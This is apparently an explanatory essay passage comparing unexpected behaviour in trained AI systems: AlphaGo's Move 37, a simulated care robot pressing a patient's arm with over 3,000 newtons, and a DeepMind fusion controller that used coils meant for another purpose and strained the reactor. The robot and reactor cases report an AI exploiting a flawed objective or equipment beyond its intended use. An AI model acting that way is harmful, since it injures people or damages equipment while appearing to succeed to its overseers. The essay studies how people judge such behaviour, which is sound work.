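AlphaGo's Move 37 is a clear example of useful unexpected behaviour. Its designers endorsed the move once they saw how it affected the game. The score was the result of the game itself, so the move exploited no loophole. Professional players have since adopted the idea in their own games, so it works well beyond AlphaGo's training. A mistake would have lost only one game of Go, so DeepMind could safely wait to see whether the move worked.

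The simulated care robot that pressed on a patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons behaved dangerously. A video of it scratching the right spot might look fine, so a person judging the behaviour would also need the force readings. The robot did lose points on a second score based on what patients would want. Nobody has tried the policy on a real arm, but the possible injury is enough to reject it without that test.

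A controller for a fusion reactor is a harder case. Researchers from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained it to hold hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. Physicists had spent years refining their own controllers for this job. The trained controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds in the real machine. Martin Riedmiller, who helped lead the project, recalls that the physicists were in awe because they had not thought this possible. The controller had used coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists agreed that the control strategy was new, but asked the team not to use it again.

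They approved of the idea but decided against using it. Unlike most exploits, the strategy worked outside the simulator, but it would fail any measure that included strain. An error would break the reactor, and the same result might be achievable in some other way. The team removed those coils from the controller's options and retrained it, and the new controller also kept the plasma stable.
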